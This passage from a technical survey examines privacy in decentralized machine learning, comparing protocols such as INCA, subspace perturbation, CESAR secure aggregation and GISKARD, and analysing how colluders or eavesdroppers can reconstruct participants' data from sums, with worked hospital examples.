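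Shatter's threat model covers only curious participants who don't collude. By the same calculation, ten colluders would together receive about 57% of every other participant's parameters each round, although they would still have to match the pieces. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone else colludes, Shatter protects a participant no better than sending complete models.

They don't consider eavesdroppers. Without encryption, someone tapping a hospital's internet connection could capture all the pieces on their way to its virtual nodes, and would then have the complete model and know which hospital it came from. Encryption would hide the contents, but the traffic could still show which virtual nodes the hospital runs. An eavesdropper who shared this with curious participants would help them reassemble the pieces.

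### Releasing data gradually

In INCA, the averaging protocol by Sabater and colleagues, each participant first adds a small amount of permanent noise to its value to protect the final average. It then divides the result into T + 1 equal portions and adds one portion to its message in each round. It also adds new temporary noise to hide that portion and subtracts the temporary noise from the previous round.

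Suppose a hospital has a value of 12, ignores the permanent noise and uses four portions of 3. If its temporary noise terms are 5, −4 and 2, it adds the following amounts:

- 3 + 5 = 8
- 3 − 5 − 4 = −6
- 3 + 4 + 2 = 9
- 3 − 2 = 1

These add up to 12. Between additions, the participants mix their messages as in ordinary gossip. A participant could instead add its whole value at the start and remove the noise gradually, but it would need larger temporary noise because the first message would depend more strongly on its data.

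If the observer misses enough messages between honest participants, only the permanent noise affects accuracy. With h honest participants out of n, the squared error of the average can come arbitrarily close to

2 ln(1.25/δ) / (h n ε²).

This is n/h times the error under central DP. In the earlier example with 100 people, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard error would be about 0.058 with 30 colluders, compared with 0.048 under central DP and 0.48 under local DP.

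A sufficient condition is that the unseen messages, taken over all rounds, connect the honest participants, so that information can pass from any one of them to any other through messages the observer hasn't read. In simulations, each participant sent one message per round, always to someone new. Even with 5,000 participants, half of them colluding, slightly more than 15 rounds were enough to meet this condition in all 100,000 runs.

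An observer who reads every message has as many equations as unknowns, so it can remove all the temporary noise and get each participant's value plus permanent noise. Protecting against this observer takes as much permanent noise as local DP, which removes INCA's advantage. The protocol therefore relies on encrypted links.

### Fixed neighbours and dropouts

INCA works poorly if participants always have the same neighbours. Sabater and colleagues prove that their conditions for near-central accuracy fail in this case if the observer sees all the messages of two honest participants. A single curious participant with two honest neighbours is enough to cause this failure.

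This doesn't prove that the protocol leaks much in such a network, but a leak does occur in the ring of five. A curious participant 1 should learn only the total x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅, hidden by the permanent noise. With equal weights and fixed neighbours, it can also calculate x₃ + 2x₄ + 3x₅, hidden only by the permanent noise. If the participants chose that noise to protect the total alone, the Rényi loss for participants 2 and 5 would be at least 2.8 times what they intended. Five hospitals with fixed links would need more permanent noise or a different protocol.

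INCA's main advantage is that it handles dropouts better. With pairwise noise, a missing participant leaves its partners' noise in the sum. In the earlier DECOR example, the three hospitals sent 53, −64 and 32. If C's message never arrives, the other two messages add up to −11 instead of 9, because B subtracted a secret of 20 that C was supposed to add.

If the hospital in the INCA example leaves after two rounds, it has added 8 − 6 = 2 instead of 6, because only its latest temporary noise term, −4, remains uncancelled. The error stays fairly small because each portion needs little noise to hide it. Other participants' data mixed into the hospital's last message is also lost. To correct for missing portions, participants keep track of how much data each message contains and divide by that amount at the end. A participant who returns before the last round can still cancel its noise.

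Sabater and colleagues compared INCA with two pairwise methods in simulations with 200 participants, 10% of whom colluded. Between 5% and 20% dropped out permanently. CorDP-DME, in which every participant shares noise with every other and nobody corrects for dropouts, had the largest error, although the comparison counted only the error from leftover noise. GOPA has a second round in which the remaining participants remove the noise they shared with those who left. Its error was close to INCA's when only one participant dropped out during that round, but much larger when a quarter or half of the dropouts happened then.

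INCA had the smallest error in every case and sent 20 messages per participant, no more than GOPA. But it spread them over 20 rounds, which gives participants more time to drop out. The size of its temporary noise was the largest needed in 1,000 simulated runs, so an unusual pattern of dropouts could require more noise. The tests covered a single average, while training would repeat the protocol for every gradient step, and the privacy losses would add up.

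### Noise that stays in the link values

Subspace perturbation, which Li, Heusdens and Christensen proposed in 2020, uses a different training algorithm to keep noise out of the result. In methods such as ADMM and PDMM, neighbours don't simply average their models. They also keep auxiliary values for each link, which gradually push their models towards agreement. In PDMM, participant i chooses its model x_i so that

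g_i = −ρ d_i x_i − Σ_j B_ij z_ij.

Here g_i is its gradient, d_i is its number of neighbours, ρ is a constant, B_ij is +1 or −1, and z_ij is the auxiliary value for its link with j.

Participants start with large random link values z and exchange them once over encrypted links. After that, they can send their models unencrypted, because each participant can update the link values from the models it receives. The algorithm gradually corrects the part of the randomness that affects the models. The rest stays in the link values throughout the run, in directions that don't affect the models, which gives the method its name.

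An eavesdropper that missed the set-up doesn't know z, so it can't calculate the gradient from the equation. But over two rounds, z changes only by known multiples of the models that participants sent. The eavesdropper can therefore subtract the equations for those rounds, which cancels the random starting values and gives the exact change in the gradient. A curious neighbour also knows the values on its own links. If all of a participant's neighbours collude, they know every z in its equation and can calculate the gradient itself, not just its change. As with the constant masks, one honest neighbour is enough to prevent this.

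For plain averaging, a change in a participant's gradient reveals nothing about its private value. Participant i's loss is (x − a_i)²/2, where a_i is its private value, so its gradient is x − a_i. When the eavesdropper subtracts one of participant i's gradients from another, a_i cancels.

In logistic regression, the change in the gradient can reveal a complete record. Suppose a participant has one record, (2, 5), and the model's error on it falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The gradient for the weights changes from (0.8, 2.0) to (0.2, 0.5), a difference of (−0.6, −1.5), and the gradient for the bias changes by −0.3. Dividing the first difference by the second gives the record, (2, 5). Larger batches would make this harder, especially if they change between rounds. Since the method reveals exact changes in the gradient, it doesn't satisfy differential privacy.

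### Whether decentralization can leak less than a server

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) use this type of algorithm to challenge Pasquini and colleagues' conclusion that decentralized learning has no privacy advantage. They measure leakage by mutual information, which is how much the messages an observer sees reduce its uncertainty about the private data. They prove that their decentralized setting leaks no more than one where a server receives every participant's gradient. The observer in the decentralized setting learns changes in individual gradients over time and sums of several participants' gradients, all of which the server could calculate from the individual gradients.

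The two papers study different algorithms and compare them with different observers:

| | Pasquini and colleagues | Yu, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | ordinary gossip training | optimisation with auxiliary link values |
| Encryption | doesn't affect the attacks, because the attacker is a recipient | needed only for the set-up |
| Observer | a curious participant, in some attacks with a favourable position | eavesdroppers and coalitions of curious participants |
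| Main comparison | other participants in federated learning, who receive only averages | a server that receives individual gradients |
| Experiments | membership inference and gradient inversion on image models | logistic regression and deep neural networks |
| Result | participants learn more about each other without a server | about the same leakage for logistic regression, less for deep networks |

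Both results can be correct. If hospitals switch from ordinary gossip to an algorithm with hidden link values, a curious hospital learns less about each neighbour than a curious server would, as long as that neighbour has another honest neighbour. Removing the server alone doesn't provide this protection.

The experiments also fit the logistic regression example, where changes in the gradient can be as revealing as the gradient itself. In a deep network, the relationship between the record and the change is more complicated, so the record is harder for an attacker to reconstruct. But the lower leakage in these tests partly depends on how good current attacks are. The information-theoretic bound guarantees that the decentralized setting is no worse than the server, but it doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

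Ji and colleagues' *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* also uses mutual information and finds that decentralized learning generally protects privacy better when no fully trusted server is available. They attribute the disagreement with Pasquini and colleagues to assumptions about the network and to attacks that don't capture all the information that leaks. Their argument is strongest for sparse networks, since a participant linked to everyone in an unprotected gossip network receives as much as a server would.

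## Secure aggregation and what the sums still reveal

In gossip averaging, a participant needs only the weighted average of its neighbours' models. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of several inputs but not the individual inputs. It comes from federated learning, where it hides individual updates from the server. In a serverless network, every participant receives its own sum, and colluding participants can compare theirs.

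### Masks that cancel in the sum

The usual method is pairwise masking, which Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, adapt to networks without a server. As in DECOR, two participants share a secret random number that one adds and the other subtracts, but here every pair shares one, not just neighbours. If M_ij is the mask that i and j share, participant i sends

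v_i + Σ_(j>i) M_ij − Σ_(j<i) M_ji.

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, hold the values 3, 6 and 12 and calculate modulo 100, so that numbers wrap around from 99 to 0. A and B share the mask 41, A and C share 70, and B and C share 58.

| Hospital | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +41 +70 | 14 |
| B | 6 | −41 +58 | 23 |
| C | 12 | −70 −58 | 84 |

The messages add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100, the correct total.

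DECOR's shared noise comes from a normal distribution, so very large noise values are less likely than small ones, and a message still reveals a little about the value behind it. With secure aggregation, every message in this example is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the hospital's value. In practice, participants generate the masks from short seeds, so the protection also depends on nobody being able to tell the masks from truly random numbers.

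As with DECOR, when a participant drops out, some masks remain in the sum. A leftover mask can be as large as the whole range, so the total becomes useless.

### One sum for each neighbourhood

In a sparse network, masks have to cancel separately at each recipient. In the ring of five, participant 1 adds up the messages from 2 and 5, and participant 3 adds up those from 2 and 4. A mask that participant 2 shares with 5 would cancel at participant 1 but not at participant 3.

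Biswas and colleagues' protocol, CESAR, therefore uses a different mask for each recipient. Participants 2 and 5 agree on one mask for their messages to participant 1, and participants 2 and 4 agree on another for their messages to participant 3. This requires encrypted connections between participants two links apart. If the weights differ, each sender can multiply its model by its weight before adding the mask. The recipient then learns only the weighted sum of its neighbours' models.

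CESAR also lets participants send only part of their models. A participant masks the parameters that both it and its partners selected, and drops any that would have too few masks. With models of up to 124 million parameters, CESAR was as accurate as unprotected training that sent the same share of parameters, but it needed 7–35% more communication. Accuracy fell by 0.36% when 10% of participants dropped out.

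An eavesdropper who copies one masked message learns nothing from it. But if the links are unencrypted, an eavesdropper who copies all the messages to a recipient can add them up just as the recipient does. Tapping every link of the ring gives it five sums:

x₂ + x₅, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄, x₃ + x₅ and x₁ + x₄.

Adding the first three sums and subtracting the last two gives 2x₂, and similar combinations give everyone else's value. The eavesdropper therefore recovers all the data, while participant 1 learns only x₂ + x₅. If the links are encrypted, the eavesdropper gets neither the masked inputs nor the sums, but participant 1 still gets its exact sum because the protocol is designed to provide it.

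### Subtracting one sum from another

Secure aggregation doesn't hide a neighbour's value from a participant who has only that neighbour. When the three hospitals in a row average their values, A's value becomes 4. A knows that 2 of this is two thirds of its own value, so the other 2 must be a third of B's value, and B started with 6. The same happens when a participant has several neighbours and all but one collude with it. In the ring of five, participants 1 and 2 can together work out the values of 5 and 3.

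Two colluders can also compare their sums. If their neighbourhoods differ by one person, subtracting one sum from the other gives that person's exact value. Biswas and colleagues state that CESAR protects exact values from coalitions of up to s participants if every value carries at least s masks, but this can't be true for coalitions that compare sums. Suppose s = 2, one colluder sums the models of a, b, c and d, and another sums those of a, b and c. Every model carries at least two masks, but the difference between the sums is d's model.

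Sums can reveal individual values even when they differ by more than one person. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) gives an example with three private values and three colluders, who learn that A + B = 7, A + C = 13 and B + C = 8. The only solution is A = 6, B = 1 and C = 7. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because the sums would reveal just as much if a trusted party had computed them.

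In plain averaging, even one participant can sometimes solve for everyone's data by combining sums from several rounds. Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D are connected in a line and hold the values 3, 6, 12 and 9. Each link has a weight of one third. B is curious but sees only the sum of A's and C's current values.

| Round | Sum that B receives | What B can work out about the starting values |
|---|---|---|
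| 1 | 15 | A + C = 15 |
| 2 | 13 | A + D = 12 |
| 3 | 13⅔ | D = 9, so A = 3 and C = 12 |

This is El Mrini and colleagues' knowledge-matrix attack, except that the attacker gets one equation per round instead of one per neighbour. It doesn't always succeed. In the ring of five, participant 1 can never learn more than x₂ + x₅ and x₃ + x₄, because the two values in each pair enter every sum with equal weight. Without secure aggregation, it could calculate all four values after two rounds.

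### Three colluders and 15 neighbours

Dekker and colleagues study private values that change during the run. Participants wake up at random, compute a secure sum over their neighbours and then update their own values. The attackers know whose values went into each sum and who has updated since, but not how anyone calculated the new value. They treat every updated value as a new unknown and can solve for a value only if it stays the same long enough to appear in several sums.

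Under these assumptions, a lone participant with at least two fixed neighbours can't recover anyone's exact value. Each sum it receives includes every neighbour once, so adding and subtracting the sums always leaves every neighbour with the same total coefficient. The participant therefore can't cancel out all but one neighbour. Hospital B could isolate one value only because it knew how the others had calculated their new values.

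A lone participant can still learn how a value changed. If only one neighbour updates between two sums, the difference between the sums is the exact change in that neighbour's model, which includes its latest gradient step. Dekker and colleagues leave the protection of such relations between values to future work.

The collusion tests used random networks of attackers and their neighbours, leaving out attackers with just one honest neighbour. When the values stayed fixed, three colluders with 15 neighbours between them found at least one exact value in 11.0% of cases. When participants in the vulnerable networks updated at random, the colluders needed an average of 8.8 rounds each before their first success, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of rounds for which training often runs.

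The success rate depends on how the colluders' neighbourhoods overlap, not on the size of the network. It rises with more colluders. It falls when they have more neighbours, unless there are also more links. The 11.0% success rate is an average over random arrangements of attackers and neighbours, so the risk in a particular network could be much higher or lower.

### Networks without short cycles

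Dekker and colleagues prove that their attack can't recover any exact value in a network without cycles, however many participants collude. In such a network, the links between colluders and honest participants form trees, each with at least two ends. Every colluder involved has at least two honest neighbours, so the participants at the ends are honest. Each of them appears in only one colluder's sums, so other colluders' sums can't cancel their values. Any combination of sums therefore contains data from at least two people or from nobody.

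More generally, k colluders fail if the network's shortest cycle has more than 2k links. A ring of 100 would in theory resist 49 colluders. But the theorem doesn't cover colluders with exactly one honest neighbour, and two adjacent colluders on a ring usually have one each. A row has no cycles, but the theorem still wouldn't have protected the row of four from hospital B, because B used its knowledge of the weights.

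Removing short cycles means removing links, which slows averaging. In simulations with 50 participants, Dekker and colleagues deleted links until the shortest cycle had a given length. A length of 25 protects against coalitions of fewer than a quarter of the participants, but at that length the network needed significantly more rounds to agree on an average. Without any cycles, the network splits as soon as an inner participant leaves, and participants at the edge have only one neighbour's values to aggregate.

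Changing neighbours, which helped against membership inference, weakens this defence. A participant who obtains sums over two different sets of neighbours learns as much as two colluders with fixed neighbours, and so counts twice towards k.

### Separating the sums when the weights are hidden

Some protocols reveal only the final weighted sum and hide the weights. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu et al.) shows that colluding participants can often work out the weights too.

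Each colluder first subtracts its own contribution and those of the other colluders, which leaves a weighted sum of its honest neighbours' models. The same few weights apply to thousands of parameters. The weights are usually simple fractions, which become small whole numbers when multiplied by a common denominator.

Suppose three colluders have the same two honest neighbours, P and Q. P's model has the parameters 4 and 1, and Q's has 1 and 7.

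| Colluder | Hidden weights of P and Q | Sum for parameter 1 | Sum for parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 6 | 15 |

For both parameters, colluder 1's sum plus colluder 3's is three times colluder 2's. A pattern that holds for every parameter almost certainly comes from the weights, so the weights of P and Q must each follow it. Each colluder also knows the total weight of its honest neighbours (3, 2 and 3 respectively), because the weights in an average add up to one before scaling.

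Only two solutions fit. One is the true set of weights, and the other gives P the weights 3, 1 and 0 and Q the weights 0, 1 and 3. The zeros would mean that colluders 1 and 3 each have only one honest neighbour. If they know they each have two, they can rule out the second solution, and subtracting colluder 2's sums from colluder 1's gives P's model.

The real attack finds these patterns with lattice reduction, a codebreaking method that searches for short vectors of whole numbers. The search time grows exponentially with the number of unknown models. But in sparse networks of 100 or 200 participants, the problem usually splits into smaller ones with at most ten members each, and on ten-member examples the search took less than 0.3 seconds on a personal computer.

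Before the search, the colluders set aside honest participants with no colluding neighbour, whose models can't leak within a single round, and anyone whose model they can get by subtraction. The rest form the core subgraph. The colluders can separate the models in it only if there are at least as many colluders as unknown honest participants, and if their neighbourhoods or weights differ enough to give one independent equation per unknown model. In a fully connected network with equal weights, all colluders get the same sum, so even a large coalition has only one equation.

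Yu and colleagues tested 100 random core subgraphs for each setting. The table shows how often the search produced a candidate list containing all the true weights.

| Core subgraph | 60% colluding | 70% colluding | 80% colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 participants, unequal weights | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| 20 participants, unequal weights | not reported | 72% | 97% |
| 10 participants, equal weights | 90% | 96% | 100% |
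| 40 participants, equal weights | 44% | 75% | 97% |

The colluders still have to find the right combination in the list. In ten sample networks with unequal weights and 60% of participants colluding, if the colluders knew who their neighbours were, the search failed in one network and left between 1 and 100 possible solutions in each of the others. If they didn't even know the number of neighbours, at least 22,000 solutions remained. With 70% colluding and known neighbours, seven of the ten networks had a single solution.

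The tests with real data used photographs (CIFAR-10), purchase records and tweets, in a network where six of ten participants colluded. In all three tasks, the search found every true weight when the sums kept eight decimal places, but only half of them with four. Thirty solutions remained, and the right one gave gradients practically identical to the originals. Some wrong solutions also produced recognisable pictures. This may be because wrong weights can blend participants' models, as in the example with P and Q, where they give two thirds of P's model and one third of Q's.

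For photographs in batches of one to eight, gradient inversion then worked about as well as it would have without secure aggregation. For tweets, the attackers recovered the exact numerical representation of the text, but converting it back into words introduced errors.

These results show that secure aggregation can fail completely against a large coalition, but they provide less evidence about small ones. The colluders get exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from a model the colluders know. In later rounds they recover individual models, which they could still use for membership inference.

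### How much secret key material is needed

Cryptographers have also asked how much secret randomness secure aggregation needs if attackers have unlimited computing power. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks*, answer this for K participants who are all connected and want the total of their inputs. Security against T colluders means that any participant who pools its knowledge with up to T others learns nothing about the remaining inputs except their total:

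I(messages; inputs | total, the coalition's inputs and keys) = 0.

Here I is mutual information. T excludes the participant itself, so T = 1 means a coalition of two. The largest meaningful value of T is K − 3, because with one more colluder only one honest participant would remain, and the total would reveal its input.

For three participants, the keys can be N₁, N₂ and −(N₁ + N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are random. Each participant broadcasts its input plus its key. The keys cancel in the total, but participant 1 can't recover either of the other two inputs because it doesn't know N₂.

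For every bit of input, each participant has to send at least one bit and hold at least one bit of key, and a group of K participants needs at least K − 1 independent key bits in total. The minimum amount of key material is the same for every permitted number of colluders, T. Sixteen participants need 15 independent keys, compared with 120 if every pair has its own mask. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) attributes this efficiency to using each key both to hide its owner's input and to help the owner recover the total.

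However, someone trustworthy has to generate the keys and deliver them privately, and participants can't safely reuse them. A hospital with a 4-megabyte model would need 4 megabytes of new key for every round. Short seeds avoid the need to deliver that much key, but they don't protect against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The group can use fewer keys if only some inputs need protection, or if they need it only against certain coalitions. *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion* (Li, Zhang and Caire, 2025) shows how to calculate the minimum, which in some cases requires solving a linear program. For K participants, the minimum is never more than K − 1. In the paper's example with five participants and two protected inputs, three independent keys are enough instead of four.

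For neighbourhood sums, the minimum number of independent keys can depend on the number of neighbours instead of the size of the network. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that two are enough for a ring and three for a prism, a network of two triangles with their corners joined. This guarantee covers only participants who act alone.

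In the prism example, participants 1 and 6 aren't neighbours. If they pool their keys, only one unknown random number protects the four messages they receive from others. They can cancel that number to find the exact difference between the inputs of participants 3 and 4, which they couldn't learn from their two sums alone.

An eavesdropper on the same prism has no keys but reads all six messages. It can combine them so that the keys cancel, leaving three independent equations, one of which gives the value of 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Participant 1 learns x₂ + x₃ + x₄, which the eavesdropper cannot work out, but learns nothing about participants 5 and 6. The eavesdropper's equations also contain information that participant 1 lacks.

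### Adding noise to the sum

Even perfect secure aggregation doesn't provide differential privacy. If one patient's record changes, the exact sum generally changes too, so an observer who knows all the other data can tell the two cases apart. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) points out that it was unclear how much the aggregate itself reveals about one participant's data. Adding noise to the sum limits how much it reveals.

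In distributed DP, as *DisAgg* (2026) defines it, each participant adds a little noise before masking its value, so that the sum contains as much noise as central DP requires. In the earlier example with 100 people, each person's noise would need only a tenth of the standard deviation that local DP requires, because the masks let observers see only the sum.

Neighbourhood sums benefit less because each contains only a few people's noise. If a recipient adds up ten neighbours' values, each neighbour can add noise with a tenth of the variance that local DP requires. For 100 participants, the standard error of the network-wide average would be about 0.15, compared with 0.48 under local DP and 0.05 under central DP. These figures assume one round and a recipient acting alone. If some of the ten neighbours collude with the recipient, the others have to supply all the noise.

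Colluders who can separate the sums are a bigger problem. When Yu and colleagues added noise to the finished sums, their original attack found none of the true weights, and an error-tolerant version found 25–50% of them, too few to recover the models. But when participants added noise to their own models before the summation, the attack still separated the noisy models.

In distributed DP, each participant also adds a small share of the noise before the summation. If a participant sends the same noisy model to all its neighbours, colluders who isolate that model find it protected by only that share. With ten contributors to each sum, the Rényi privacy loss is then ten times what the participants intended, and two colluders can be enough to cause this loss.

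Drawing new noise for each recipient would help, because the difference between two sums would then contain the full noise of both. Two colluding recipients would at most double the privacy loss, and increasing it tenfold would take ten of them.

Instead of neighbourhood sums, GISKARD, by Touat and colleagues, computes a noisy median of each parameter across the whole network. The protocol counts how many participants' values lie below the midpoint of a range, adds noise to the count and uses the result to choose which half of the range to search next. Small committees do the counting on secret shares, so nobody sees an exact count.

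A committee has on the order of log n members, and each participant's communication grows only as a power of log n. The closest competing designs concentrate the work on a few participants, whose communication grows as n log² n. In tests, GISKARD reduced the heaviest individual load by almost three orders of magnitude.

The method suits very large networks. Narrowing the range from −1 to 1 to a width of 0.001 takes 11 counts. Under the paper's formulas, protecting a participant's entire dataset with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 16 participants to each count, even for a single parameter. This noise would hardly matter among a million participants, but it would make the counts useless for five hospitals. If the hospitals only need to hide individual patients, a noisy sum of their models needs much less noise.
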